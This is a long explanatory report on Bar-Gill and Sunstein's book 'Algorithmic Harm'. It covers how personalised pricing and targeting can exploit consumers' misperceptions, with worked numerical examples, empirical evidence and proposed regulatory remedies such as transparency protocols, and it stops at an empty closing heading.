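# "Algorithmic Harm" by Oren Bar-Gill and Cass Sunstein: the argument, the proposed rules and the critics

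## What the book claims and how it grew out of earlier papers

*Algorithmic Harm* (2025), by Oren Bar-Gill and Cass Sunstein, is about what happens to buyers when sellers use software to decide what to offer each buyer and how much to charge. Its central claim is that such software usually helps people who have the relevant information and reason well about it, and often hurts people who lack information or make predictable errors of judgement.

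In *Q&A with Dr. Cass Sunstein on new book "Algorithmic Harm"*, an interview for CHIBE, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, Sunstein gives the example of a hair-restoration product that probably does not work. A seller who knows nothing about individual shoppers has to advertise it to everyone, and most people will ignore it. A seller with good data can pick out the people most inclined to believe in a cure and advertise to them.

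Bar-Gill is a lawyer and economist who moved from Harvard to New York University in July 2025. He has long studied how companies design contracts around their customers' mistakes, the subject of his 2012 book *Seduction by Contract*. Sunstein is a law professor at Harvard who headed the White House Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs under President Obama. Oxford University Press published *Algorithmic Harm* in spring 2025, in May according to *Consumer Mindset*, NYU Law's profile of Bar-Gill.

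### The vocabulary

By "algorithmic harm" Bar-Gill and Sunstein mean the injury people suffer when an algorithm exploits their lack of information or their behavioural biases. A behavioural bias is a systematic error of judgement, such as unrealistic optimism or present bias (giving too much weight to the near future). The definition is narrower than the phrase suggests. It excludes the damage done by a program that leaks medical records, for example, because that damage does not depend on anyone's ignorance or bias. In shopping, the term covers two rather different injuries: buying something worthless, like the baldness cure, and paying too much for something good.

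"Willingness to pay" is the most a buyer would pay for a product. Economics textbooks usually derive it from what people like and what they can afford. Bar-Gill (2019), in *Algorithmic Price Discrimination*, adds a third factor, mistakes. He gives the example of two people with identical tastes and budgets who would get the same benefit from joining a health club. Both will go once a month at most. One knows this, but the other expects to go at least once a week and will therefore pay more for membership. Bar-Gill calls this mistake a "misperception", which he defines broadly as any mistake that affects willingness to pay, whether it comes from ignorance or bias.

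"Consumer surplus" is what a product is actually worth to its buyers minus what they pay. Suppose the hopeful member pays $50 a month for a membership that he believes is worth $60 to him but is actually worth $20. He thinks he gains $10 a month, but his surplus is negative $30. The book's harshest language concerns losses of this kind. Harvard Law School's *Faculty books in brief* (2025) quotes Bar-Gill and Sunstein describing the exploitation of biases as "what might be seen as a form of theft". The words "might be seen as" are needed because the member did agree to the price.

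In "S markets" most consumers are sophisticated, meaning informed and rational, and in "U markets" most are unsophisticated. CEME's *'Algorithmic Harm' by Oren Bar-Gill and Cass Sunstein*, a review by the project manager Akin Akinbusoye, quotes the book's overarching conclusion that "algorithmic differentiation is generally beneficial in S markets but often harmful in U markets." Differentiation includes personalised pricing, where different people pay different prices for the same product, and targeting, where different people see different products.

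Akinbusoye finds the two-way split too crude. He points out that an engineer, a product manager and a marketing executive each understand something different about AI, and that a consumer who is sophisticated in one domain may be much less so in another. The review also reports a partial answer from Bar-Gill and Sunstein, which is that the letters refer to how likely people are to make mistakes, not to two fixed types of person. On that reading, one person can be an S consumer of running shoes and a U consumer of mortgages, which answers the point about domains. A practical problem remains, because real markets hold a mixture of people and somebody has to decide how many mistakes it takes to make a market a U market.

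### From prices alone to prices and products

The work behind the book began with personalised pricing, the subject of Bar-Gill's March 2019 article in the *University of Chicago Law Review*. The practice was already in use by then. Bar-Gill cited a study by Aniko Hannak and co-authors, who used data from three hundred consumers visiting sixteen shopping and travel websites. They found evidence of personalisation on nine of the sites, and in some cases the sites altered prices by hundreds of dollars.

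The article's argument has two stages. In the first, willingness to pay is assumed to reflect only preferences and budgets. A seller with enough market power who can estimate the most each customer will pay charges slightly less than that and keeps nearly all the gain from every sale. Customers are worse off than under a single price. But the seller can also serve people who would have refused the single price and will pay more than the product costs to make, and these extra sales increase efficiency.

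If customers overestimate a product's value, the seller bases the price on that inflated estimate, and customers who gained nothing in the first case now lose money. Some also buy products that cost more to make than they are worth to the buyer, which shrinks the efficiency gain and may turn it into a loss. Bar-Gill concluded that misperception greatly strengthens the case for legal intervention. He thought overestimation was the more likely mistake in this setting and discussed underestimation in an appendix.

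The phrase "generally beneficial in S markets" is surprising, because informed and rational buyers lose from personalised pricing in the 2019 model. According to CEME, Bar-Gill and Sunstein still hold in the book that personalised pricing in S markets reduces consumer surplus while raising overall efficiency. So "beneficial" has to cover more than how much money buyers keep. Some of the benefit is access to products. In Harvard Magazine's *Controlling AI Influence Over Consumers*, from March 2024, Bar-Gill argued that lower prices for people with less money, or less interest in a product, let them buy what they would otherwise go without. The rest probably comes from the book's move beyond prices, since informed shoppers can benefit from being shown, for example, shoes that fit better.

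That move came in *Algorithmic Harm in Consumer Markets* (Bar-Gill, Sunstein and Talgam-Cohen, 2023), which dealt with products as well as prices. The new co-author, Inbal Talgam-Cohen, is a computer scientist who was then at the Technion in Israel. The paper circulated as a Harvard discussion paper in January 2023 and appeared in the *Journal of Legal Analysis* later that year.

Bar-Gill, Sunstein and Talgam-Cohen explained their method in a post of the same title for the Oxford law faculty's blog, using a grid of two rows and two columns. One row is a market of perfectly informed, perfectly rational consumers, and the other is a market of consumers who are imperfectly informed, imperfectly rational or both. One column is a "pre-algorithmic" world, where everyone gets the same product at the same price, and the other is a world where sellers vary the product or price between consumers. They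 find the harm by comparing the two columns within a row, first for prices and then for products.

Bar-Gill and Sunstein conceded in the same post that sellers differentiated between customers, and exploited the ill-informed, long before machine learning. They claim the difference is one of degree, because an algorithm can identify a particular person's gaps in knowledge or judgement, while older sellers could only guess at broad groups. Software that can find the person who will fall for a pointless insurance policy can also find the person with diabetes who would gain from hearing about a suitable treatment, so they do not simply propose to ban personalisation.

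The preferred remedies changed between 2019 and 2023. In 2019 Bar-Gill wanted regulators to respond to personalised prices with personalised law, such as a price cap or a disclosure fitted to the individual buyer. He also saw a new argument for privacy protection, though he worried that cutting off the data would also deprive consumers of its benefits. The 2023 paper emphasises making algorithms transparent and policing how firms design them. Talgam-Cohen's influence may explain part of the shift, because the authors say they based those proposals on recent computer science as well as economics.

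### What the book adds, and where its pages go

Harvard Magazine described the coming book as an expansion of the 2023 paper, and comparing the two supports that description. Bar-Gill and Sunstein wrote the book without Talgam-Cohen. They kept the paper's main conclusion almost word for word, but replaced "PI-PR" (perfectly informed and perfectly rational) and "II-IR" (imperfectly informed or imperfectly rational) with the letters S and U. The new labels are easier to read and slightly more accurate, since no real shopper is perfectly informed. They don't change the logic. The 2023 paper had already described the two markets as theoretical archetypes at the ends of a continuum.

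"Targeting" also replaces the 2023 term, "algorithmic quality discrimination", and the blog post already gave "product targeting" as a synonym.

The larger difference is that the book has separate chapters on several subjects that the authors covered only briefly, or left out, in their summary of the paper.

| Subject | Pages in the book | Earlier treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised pricing (chapters 1 and 2) | 15–42 | Main subject of the 2019 article; one of two categories of harm in the 2023 blog post |
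| Targeting (chapter 3) | 43–57 | The other category in the blog post |
| Algorithmically enhanced misperceptions (chapter 4) | 58–63 | Not a separate category in the blog post |
| Coordination between sellers (chapter 5) | 64–67 | Not in the blog post |
| Race and sex discrimination (chapter 6) | 68–80 | A section of the blog post |
| Consumer-side algorithms (chapter 7) | 81–90 | Closing paragraph of the blog post |
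| Policy and law (chapters 8 to 11) | 91–120 | Discussed in the 2019 article and the 2023 paper |
| Labour markets (chapter 12) | 121–126 | A short passage in the 2019 article |
| Political markets (chapter 13) | 127–133 | Not in the blog post |

Some of these chapters can be traced to earlier papers. Consumer-side algorithms are tools that work for the buyer, such as price-comparison apps and voice assistants that help with shopping. Bar-Gill and colleagues welcomed them in 2023 but doubted that they could remove the harm, because of structural asymmetries between sellers and buyers. The chapter on labour goes back further, to a comment near the start of the 2019 article. Bar-Gill wrote there that employers increasingly use data to set a wage just above the minimum a particular employee will accept, and that this minimum can rest on a misperception, just as the most a shopper will pay can.

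While the book was in preparation, Bar-Gill told Harvard Magazine that algorithms were beginning to create biases and make them worse. The chapter on enhanced misperceptions takes up this worry. Until then, the argument had mostly treated biases as something an algorithm finds and uses. In one of the article's examples, an algorithm that detects that a person puts too much weight on the near future could flood that person with advertisements for floating-rate mortgages, which are often cheap at first and costly over the life of the loan. This is a more serious charge than overcharging. If sellers can create the mistake, a market that starts out sophisticated may not stay that way, and sellers partly determine which markets are S and which are U.

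Consumer markets take up 76 of the main text's 136 pages, law 30, politics seven and labour six. Politics and labour get little space, given that the book's abstract stresses them most. Bar-Gill and Sunstein close the abstract with a warning that democracy and self-government are at risk. They also promise responses to dangers facing "consumers, investors, workers, and voters", although the book has no chapter on investors.

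The book is narrower than its subtitle, *Protecting People in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, suggests. It is mostly about shoppers, and the AI it covers is mostly software that predicts what someone will buy and at what price. It has no chapter on jobs lost to automation, accidents, or AI systems that escape human control. Bar-Gill told NYU Law that AI adds a new level of differentiation. He imagined a firm that combines a person's facial images with their text messages to work out when they are emotionally vulnerable and open to a bad offer.

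None of this weakens the argument about consumers, which Bar-Gill and Sunstein had been developing since 2019 and still lead with. In *Algorithmic Harm: A Response to Critics* (2026), they summarise the book as a claim about how personalisation benefits and harms consumers, with unsophisticated consumers most exposed to the harm.

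## How to judge whether personalised prices and offers harm buyers

Bar-Gill and Sunstein judge whether personalised pricing harms buyers by comparing the market with a "no-differentiation benchmark" of one product at one price. They do not count a difference in price between buyers as harm in itself. A buyer who pays more than a neighbour may still be better off than under the benchmark.

The next step is to find out what drives willingness to pay in that market, especially how much of it comes from misperception. Consumer surplus and total welfare are then each estimated with and without the algorithm. Total welfare adds the seller's profit to consumer surplus and so measures efficiency. The two can move in opposite directions, and Bar-Gill accepted in 2019 that the verdict then depends on how much weight society gives to efficiency and distribution, unless taxes and transfers can make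 up the losses.

### A worked example of personalised pricing

In this invented example, a seller with no competitors offers a product that costs 20 to supply. Its true value to potential buyers is spread evenly from 0 to 100. The results are this report's own calculations using Bar-Gill's 2019 model, and each is an average over all potential buyers, including those who buy nothing.

If buyers judge the product accurately, the seller's best single price is 60. Two-fifths of people buy, and they gain 20 each on average, so consumer surplus averaged over everyone is 8. The seller makes 40 on each sale, or 16 averaged over everyone, which brings total welfare to 24. If the seller instead uses an algorithm to learn the most each person will pay, it charges exactly that and sells to everyone who values the product at more than 20. Consumer surplus falls to zero, but total welfare rises to 32,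 because people who value the product at between 20 and 60 now buy it, and it is worth more to them than it costs to supply.

| Buyers' mistake | Consumer surplus, single price | Consumer surplus, personalised | Total welfare, single price | Total welfare, personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0 | 24 | 32 |
| Overvalue by 10 | 5.6 | −9 | 25.9 | 31.5 |
| Overvalue by 50 | −11.4 | −50 | 30.9 | 30 |
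| Undervalue by 20 | 10.5 | 12 | 19.5 | 30 |

When everyone overvalues the product by 10, the algorithm charges each buyer 10 more than the product is worth to them. Nine people in ten buy, so the average loss across everyone is 9. At a single price the average was a gain of 5.6, so personalisation leaves people 14.6 worse off on average, compared with 8 when they value the product accurately. When everyone overvalues it by 50, personalisation leaves them 38.6 worse off on average, even though buyers were already losing money at the single price of 85.

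Personalisation still raises welfare when buyers overvalue the product by 10, and lowers it only slightly when they overvalue it by 50. The fall comes from selling to the fifth of people for whom the product is worth less than the 20 it costs to supply. In this example, personalisation reduces welfare only when buyers overvalue the product by more than 40. But buyers lose from even a small mistake, and their loss grows with it. So the case against personalised pricing here is mostly that it moves money from mistaken buyers to the seller, and someone who cares only about efficiency would object only when the mistakes are large.

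The example assumes that the algorithm assesses each buyer perfectly, which no real algorithm does. Bar-Gill made the same assumption in 2019 but noted that most of the results also hold when the seller's estimates are imperfect.

### Prices based on past purchases

A seller who can't estimate willingness to pay directly may still know who bought last time. The 2023 paper studies this with a two-period model. Let values again run from 0 to 100, and let the product cost nothing to supply. A seller who ignores past purchases charges 50 in both periods, and consumer surplus over the two periods is 25.

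If the seller starts using purchase records without buyers knowing, it charges about 57 in the first period. Anyone who buys has revealed a value of at least 57 and pays that price again in the second period, while those who didn't buy are offered a price of about 29. Surplus falls to 22.4. People who value the product at between 29 and 57 gain, and everyone above that range loses about 14 over the two periods.

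If buyers do know, some of them hold back at first, because buying early would mark them out for a higher price later. The seller has to cut the first price to 30 to attract the buyers it wants to identify. People with values above 60 buy at 30 and then pay 60 in the second period, when everyone else can buy at 30. Buyers' surplus rises to 32.5, and no buyer is worse off than under the benchmark. Even the keenest pay 90 in total instead of 100. The seller's profit falls from 50 to 45, so it would do better by promising to keep no record of who bought, provided buyers believed the promise.

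In this model, buyers are harmed because they don't know about the pricing practice, although they know what the product is worth to them. In theory, this is easier to fix than a misjudgement of the product, because telling buyers about the practice turns their loss into a gain.

According to CEME, Bar-Gill and Sunstein say in the book that this sort of pricing may benefit people with a low willingness to pay, who are likely to be poorer. The model supports this for both aware and unaware buyers. But low willingness to pay is only a rough sign of poverty, since a rich person with little interest in the product would get the same discount. Bar-Gill and Sunstein also expect price differences to widen as sellers collect more data on past behaviour, which the model can't show because it covers only two periods.

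### Offering different products to different people

Targeting needs its own example because the seller chooses what people see as well as what they pay. In the 2023 paper's example, one car is worth 200 to any buyer and another is worth 100, but biased buyers think the worse car is worth 300. We can ignore production costs and assume that each car sells for half of what its intended buyers think it is worth.

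When half the buyers have the bias, a seller who must offer everyone the same car earns most by offering the good one. Everyone buys it at 100, and each buyer gains 100. A targeting algorithm lets the seller keep offering the good car to unbiased buyers while showing the inferior one to biased buyers, who pay 150 for a car worth 100. The unbiased buyers still gain 100 each, but the biased buyers lose 50 each, so average buyer surplus falls from 100 to 25.

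When three-quarters of buyers have the bias, a seller without an algorithm prefers to sell them the inferior car at 150 and forgo the other buyers, so average buyer surplus is −37.5. With targeting, the biased buyers do as badly as before, but the remaining quarter now get the good car, which raises average surplus to −12.5.

The algorithm does harm in the market with fewer biased buyers and helps in the market with more, because the benchmark protects biased buyers only while there are enough sophisticated ones for the seller to want to please. Once biased buyers dominate, that protection is already gone, and targeting helps the sophisticated buyers. This is why the book's conclusion about U markets needs the word "often". A regulator who looked only at the average would miss that three-quarters of the buyers in the second market still lose 50 each.

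Sellers can also vary quality for reasons unrelated to buyers' tastes. In a 2019 article, Bar-Gill cites CableOne, an American cable company that boasted of giving worse service to customers with low credit scores.

The most disturbing example from the book in CEME's review is a leaked internal Facebook document. It reportedly showed the company identifying when young users felt stressed, defeated or anxious, and using those states to aim advertising at them. When the document became public in 2017, Facebook said it did not offer tools for targeting people by emotional state. The document is better evidence of what a platform can detect than of what anyone lost, since measuring a loss would require knowing what the teenagers saw and bought. But it suggests that a person's vulnerability to advertising can change within a day.

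### Where the harm shrinks or disappears

People can also undervalue products. In the last row of the table, buyers think the product is worth 20 less than it is. The personalising seller can charge only what they believe it is worth, so every buyer gets a bargain of 20, and many more people buy than at a single price. Buyers' surplus rises from 10.5 to 12, and welfare rises by more than half. If buyers in this example undervalue the product by less than 16, personalisation still reduces their surplus, but never below zero. These results are less reassuring if, as Bar-Gill thought, people undervalue products less often than they overvalue them.

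Some personalised prices depend on the seller's costs instead of how much the buyer is willing to pay. Lending is the usual example, since a borrower who is less likely to repay costs the lender more. Bar-Gill considers this pricing much less objectionable and likely to help consumers overall, because careful borrowers stop subsidising risky ones. He mentions start-ups that used data from people's phones to judge their creditworthiness and offer them small loans at lower interest rates. It is fair to object that riskier borrowers will presumably pay more, but that is different from objecting that lenders exploit them.

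Competition protects buyers the most. If rivals push the price in the worked example down to the cost of 20, accurate buyers have an average surplus of 32. Buyers who overvalue the product by 50 have an average surplus of 30, compared with −50 under a personalising monopolist. Competition stops the seller from charging these buyers more because they overvalue the product, but it doesn't correct their mistake, so a fifth of them still pay more than the product is worth to them.

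That protection depends on buyers comparing offers, and sellers may be able to tell who doesn't. Bar-Gill's 2019 article notes that the insurer Allstate was criticised for adjusting prices according to how likely each customer was to shop around. But in *Algorithmic Pricing*, Spann, Bertini and colleagues (2024) conclude from interviews and a survey that managers expect pricing algorithms to sharpen price competition, and that fear of a customer backlash discourages unfair uses. The survey had only 71 usable responses, and about four-fifths of the companies did less than a quarter of their business online, so it is weak evidence about the sellers best placed to personalise.

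### What sellers actually do

Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra ran the best-known field experiment on personalised pricing in 2015 with ZipRecruiter, a website that charges employers a monthly fee to advertise jobs. They reported it in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023). The company first quoted new customers random prices from $19 to $399; the standard price was $99. Dubé and Misra used the responses, and what customers had disclosed when registering, to train a model that set a price for each customer. They then tested the model's prices on a new group of customers.

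Dubé and Misra estimated that a better single price would raise profit by 55% and that personalising prices would add another 19%. Total consumer surplus fell under personalisation, as the standard theory predicts, yet more than 60% of customers did better than they would have under the improved single price. The choice of benchmark matters a lot, because that price was well above the $99 customers had been paying. The buyers were businesses using a recruitment site, and Dubé and Misra treated their willingness to pay as a measure of real benefit, so the data could not distinguish employers who were too optimistic about finding staff through the site from those who were right.

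More recent evidence on ordinary shoppers comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency. In July 2024 it ordered eight companies to hand over information about what it calls "surveillance pricing". FTC staff (2025) summarised documents from six of them, including Mastercard and McKinsey, that sell or advise on pricing and targeting tools. Together the six had at least 250 clients, among them grocers, clothing shops and online casinos. The tools ranged from setting prices for a whole group of stores to choosing discounts for individuals, and they could use data including location, past purchases and how far down a page someone scrolled. Several firms claimed that their tools increased clients' revenue by 2 to 5%, and several claimed that they raised profit margins by 1 to 4%.

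One example in the summaries closely fits the book's theory. A car dealership could use a shopper's behaviour at an in-store kiosk to classify them as a first-time buyer, infer that they know less about the options, and promote particular financing rates to them. In another example, a pharmacy withholds a discount from regular customers because they will probably buy anyway, which is pricing by preference or habit. But both examples only show what the tools could do. The staff did not report finding a dealership or pharmacy that had done this, some of the companies denied that their tools set individual prices, and the staff described their work on the effects on prices as unfinished.

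In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), Ferguson criticised the FTC for publishing "hypothetical use cases rather than robust factual findings". That criticism is reasonable for the car-dealership example, but less so for the client numbers and revenue claims, which came from company documents. Ferguson became the agency's chair a few days later and closed the accompanying request for public comments less than a week after it opened, according to Retail Brew's *New FTC chair shuts down public comment on retailers’ surveillance pricing* (2025).

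Gardner and Gedye (2026), in *Same Cart, Different Price*, describe a test of real prices on Instacart, the American grocery-delivery company. In September 2025, 437 volunteers filled identical baskets from the same shops at the same time and took screenshots. The investigators, from Consumer Reports and two advocacy groups, accepted about 200 complete submissions from three Safeway and two Target stores. They found more than one price for 74% of the products. A carton of eggs cost $3.99 for some people and as much as $4.79 for others, and basket totals varied by about 7% on average.

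Different people certainly saw different prices, but it is unclear whether the differences had anything to do with who they were. Instacart said that it assigned customers to price groups at random and used no personal data. Gardner and Gedye answer that patents held by Instacart and its pricing subsidiary mention purchase history, age and income. Instacart attributed this to overly broad drafting. Gardner and Gedye also report that 92% of shoppers faced more than the lowest price, but random assignment would produce roughly the same result, since each store had between four and eight price groups. Nothing in the test contradicts Instacart's account. The company stopped the price tests in December 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

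Random tests are not necessarily harmless. A seller has to vary prices to learn how people respond, and ZipRecruiter's personalised prices began with random ones. The volunteers also found pricing that came closer to exploiting a behavioural bias than the egg prices did. Everyone saw the same sale price of $3.99 for a box of saltine crackers, but the "original" price beside it was $5.93, $5.99 or $6.69, depending on the shopper. The only obvious reason to vary that number is to see how much a bigger apparent discount persuades people to buy. But Gardner and Gedye don't show that Instacart targeted the shoppers most easily swayed.

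This evidence shows that prices differ between people, that firms sell tools that can personalise them, and that doing so can be profitable. None of it shows a seller charging particular people more because they are biased. The Allstate case comes nearest, but it is ambiguous, because someone who doesn't compare insurance quotes may not know about the savings or may simply be busy. The lack of evidence doesn't prove that exploitation is rare. An algorithm trained to maximise profit could learn to charge people more because of their misperceptions without anyone at the company planning it, and outsiders who see only the prices could not tell that it had.

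A US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on surveillance pricing on 4 August 2026, although researchers and businesses still have no agreed definition of the practice (Nordqvist, *Customer data is moving deeper into pricing decisions*, 2026). In November the New York City Council moved to ban it, according to Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026). Definitions that rely on the use of personal data cover both prices based on buyers' preferences and prices based on their mistakes, so they are broader than the harm that Bar-Gill and Sunstein describe.

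### Shifting sophistication and emergencies

In a further objection to the two-way split, Akinbusoye argues that even informed people suffer from confirmation bias and fall behind when technology changes quickly. The worked example suggests that this objection is less damaging than it sounds, because buyers who are slightly wrong lose only slightly more than buyers who are right, and there is no point at which a market suddenly becomes a U market. But the example also shows that the S and U labels leave out the size of a mistake and mark only its likelihood. A market where everyone is wrong by 10 could call for a very different response from one where a few people are wrong by 200.

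His other objection is harder to answer. He argues that emergencies, windfalls and sudden changes in income also drive purchases, and that they don't fit the division between sophisticated and unsophisticated buyers. A family whose boiler fails in January will pay a great deal for a quick repair without making any mistake. In the model, their desperation counts as a strong preference, so a repair firm that detects it and triples its price takes most of their surplus without pushing it below zero. Total welfare may even rise because the repair happens. The family is therefore in the same category as a rich person who pays extra for a good seat at the opera.

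Many people would find the boiler case much worse. Bar-Gill and Sunstein could reply that they set out to identify one kind of harm, and that they still count the fall in consumer surplus. They could add that emergencies leave people little time to compare prices, which weakens competition, and that panic causes errors. The FTC staff's hypothetical company that advertises stress-relief supplements to homeowners during a flood might be exploiting either need or confusion. But the method doesn't include the principle that taking advantage of need is wrong in itself, so it gives no special reason to condemn a seller who does this to the family that understands its situation perfectly and has nowhere else to turn.

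## How regulators would detect the harm and correct it

Regulators can rarely tell from prices alone whether a seller is exploiting buyers' mistakes. Bar-Gill and Sunstein start with giving buyers better information, a remedy that doesn't depend on knowing this. They then propose ways to find out what drives an algorithm's decisions, and turn last to limits, liability and bans.

In an example from the 2023 paper, a credit card issuer uses a black-box algorithm, a machine-learning system that turns inputs into outputs in ways even its makers can't see. The issuer tends to offer people with little retirement savings a card with a low introductory rate and a high long-term rate.

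In an invented example, this card charges no interest for the first year and 30% a year afterwards, while the issuer's ordinary card charges 15% throughout. Someone who borrows $3,000 and repays it after a year saves $450 by taking the introductory offer. Someone who plans to repay after a year but takes three, paying only the interest until then, pays $1,800 in interest instead of $1,350 on the ordinary card. Present-biased people are more likely to make this mistake, and the same bias may explain why they have saved so little.

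### Informing and debiasing buyers

Sunstein told Ritholtz on the Bloomberg podcast *At The Money* that the "first line of defense" is standard consumer protection, which means helping people know what they are buying and avoid errors such as unrealistic optimism. He said he dislikes heavy-handed regulation.

The card issuer might have to state what a $3,000 balance costs over three years on each of its two cards. That would correct a mistake about the terms, but a borrower who is sure of repaying within a year would ignore the three-year figure. Bar-Gill therefore argued in *Seduction by Contract* that disclosures should cover how people use a product as well as its terms. An issuer with a good predictive algorithm could tell each applicant how long similar customers take to repay.

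The evidence on disclosure is discouraging. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement. Shorter and more prominent notices don't necessarily do much better. The Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure Act of 2009 (the CARD Act) requires American card statements to show the monthly payment that would clear the balance in three years and the interest saved by paying it. Sumit Agarwal and three co-authors (2015), in *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, found that slightly more people then paid exactly that amount, but found no change in overall payments.

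Disclosure also has a weakness against an algorithm that learns. If a warning deters most borrowers, the algorithm can learn to target those who still accept the offer.

### Opening the black box

Sunstein's second safeguard is a right to algorithmic transparency. He told Ritholtz that it would be good to know what Amazon's algorithm is doing, but that efforts to find out shouldn't invade the company's legitimate rights.

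Transparency is simple when a firm wrote the rule itself. If the issuer's programmers decided that anyone with less than $5,000 in retirement savings should get the introductory card, the issuer can disclose that rule. Publishing the code of a black-box algorithm would reveal very little, because the algorithm is programmed to maximise profit and derives its rules from data on thousands of past customers.

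The 2023 paper describes two methods, called transparency protocols, for finding the inputs that most influence a black-box algorithm. Both produce a simple, readable imitation of the algorithm.

One protocol uses a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions. The regulator runs many applicants' records through the issuer's algorithm and notes which card each applicant would get. It then trains the tree to reproduce those results, so it doesn't matter at this stage whether the applicants would repay. The tree has only three layers, so it sorts applicants into at most eight groups and stays readable. The top question is the one that best separates people who get the introductory card from people who don't. If it concerns retirement savings, the regulator has found a strong influence on the offers without reading any code.

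The other protocol uses a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. The regulator chooses the weights that best match the algorithm's offers, then keeps only the few inputs with the most influence. The weights show the direction and size of each input's influence, such as how much the gap between the introductory and long-term rates shrinks with every extra $1,000 saved. But a linear model can miss the effects of combinations of inputs. If the algorithm singles out people with high incomes and low savings, for example, the tree is more likely to reveal it.

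Both methods can wrongly reassure a regulator. If one applicant in ten gets the introductory card, a copy that predicts the ordinary card for everyone will be right 90% of the time without showing why anyone gets the introductory card. So the regulator has to check how well the copy performs on the people who get the suspect offer.

### Three tests for exploitation

Even a perfect copy would show only that retirement saving influences the offers. The regulator still has to connect that influence to a bias, and the 2023 paper suggests three ways to do this.

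The easiest way to detect harm is to look for suspicious inputs. Low retirement saving is suspicious because present bias makes people save too little. But people also save little because they are young or poorly paid, or because they understand the consequences and would still rather spend the money now. A decision tree that copies the issuer's algorithm may also be misleading, because several different trees can fit equally well. A tree based on age and income might match the algorithm as closely as one based on savings. The issuer could then present the innocent-looking tree and the regulator the suspicious one, and comparing their accuracy wouldn't show which to believe.

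A more direct test is to measure applicants' bias and check whether that bias is itself a main driver of the offers. Regulators can measure it by surveying a sample of applicants. A standard method for present bias is to ask whether they would prefer $100 today or $110 in a month, and then $100 in twelve months or $110 in thirteen. Someone who takes the $100 in the first case but waits for the $110 in the second is probably present-biased. To measure optimism, regulators could ask applicants how soon they expect to repay and compare their answers with when they actually repay.

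The regulator then adds each person's bias score to the inputs it uses to build the tree or linear model. If the score appears near the top, the algorithm is tracking the bias, even though the issuer never had the survey answers. A low ranking is harder to interpret because survey answers are noisy, and someone may take the $100 today because the rent is due. If retirement saving predicts present bias better than the survey does, it will replace the survey score in the model, and the algorithm will appear not to track the bias even though it does.

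The remaining test compares biased and unbiased applicants who are otherwise alike. It uses regression, a statistical method that estimates the difference between two groups while holding chosen characteristics, called controls, constant. The choice of controls can determine the result. In the invented figures below, the algorithm offers the introductory card to 70% of people with little savings and 20% of people with ample savings.

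| Applicants | Little saved: offered the card | Ample savings: offered the card | All: offered the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 present-biased | 560 of 800 (70%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 600 (60%) |
| 1,000 unbiased | 140 of 200 (70%) | 160 of 800 (20%) | 300 (30%) |

Biased people are twice as likely to get the offer. If the regulator controls for savings, though, the difference disappears, because biased and unbiased applicants with similar savings are treated the same. The issuer would ask for that control. The regulator should refuse it if the algorithm uses savings to find biased people, since the control would then remove the effect under investigation. But leaving out too many controls is also a mistake. If the biased applicants were poorer and the algorithm was responding to their income, a regression without income would wrongly attribute the difference to bias. Statistics can't determine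 which controls are fair, so a court would have to decide which reasons for treating borrowers differently are legitimate.

American discrimination law already has a procedure for arguments of this kind. A rule or practice has a "disparate impact" when it disproportionately harms a group without mentioning that group. In the traditional three-step test for housing and lending, the plaintiff first shows this effect. The defendant may then offer a business justification, and the plaintiff can respond that a less discriminatory practice would serve the same interest.

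Present-biased people are not a protected group, so a borrower couldn't bring such a claim on their behalf today. The steps would still suit the card case well. The issuer would probably argue that people with few savings default more often. The regulator could reply that a higher flat rate would cover that risk without using a free first year to attract people who misjudge how quickly they will repay. The law became a weaker model in April 2025, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority.

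### Limits, liability and bans

If the tests indicate exploitation, regulators can restrict the algorithm's design. They could forbid the issuer to use retirement savings as an input, but age, income and spending patterns may together reveal nearly the same information. A limit on the output is harder to evade. For example, regulators could require the issuer to program the algorithm so that the long-term rate never exceeds the introductory rate by more than a fixed amount. Under that rule, regulators also would not have to prove who is biased.

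The CARD Act gives the best evidence that such limits can work. It required credit card issuers to get a customer's consent before charging fees for exceeding the credit limit, and it led to caps on late fees, at first $25 for one late payment and $35 for another within six months. Agarwal and co-authors studied 160 million accounts and used small-business cards, which the Act didn't cover, for comparison. They estimated that the fee limits saved consumers $11.9 billion a year, reducing borrowing costs by 1.6% of average balances overall and by more than 5.3% for people with poor credit scores. Issuers could have recovered the money by raising interest charges or lending less, but the researchers found no sign of either.

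The same study found almost no benefit from the new information on statements, and the contrast is a strong argument for going beyond disclosure. But it doesn't show that caps would work as well on personalised prices, because late fees were standard charges that a regulator could easily see and limit. In *Algorithmic Price Fairness*, Grochowski (2026) argues that both price caps and disclosure mandates are poorly suited to prices built on hidden correlations and individual baselines. He proposes that firms explain the main factors behind a personalised price, show buyers a reference price such as the non-personalised one, and let them exclude sensitive data. The explanations would be close to the transparency Bar-Gill and Sunstein want. The reference price may be more practical, because an applicant who saw both cards side by side would at least know there was a choice.

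Liability applies after the harm has occurred, through fines or damages. According to Harvard Magazine, basing a price on what a consumer knows may already be illegal in some circumstances. For financial products, the closest existing rule is the federal ban on "abusive" practices, which include taking unreasonable advantage of a consumer's failure to understand a product's costs or risks. The card case fits that description fairly well, but it is hard to prove that a firm took such advantage, so liability depends on the transparency protocols and tests.

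Bar-Gill and Sunstein reserve outright bans for egregious cases because a ban also removes the benefits of personalisation. If a regulator banned the introductory card, the careful borrower who repays after a year would lose $450. A ban does the least harm when hardly anyone benefits from the offer, as with the baldness cure.

In June 2026, the *Jerusalem Review of Legal Studies* published Bar-Gill and Sunstein's reply to a set of comments on the book. In it, they discuss some benefits of personalisation and some drawbacks of forbidding it, address challenges to the feasibility of their preferred approaches, and ask whether, and in what sense, algorithms might be said to have "an unconscious".

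Some kinds of liability depend on what a defendant knew or meant to do, and the issuer's staff may never have intended to target present-biased people. But a firm that has run a transparency protocol can't easily claim that it didn't know what was driving its offers. This could discourage firms from running one voluntarily, so a legal duty to do so would probably be necessary.

### Who would police the algorithms

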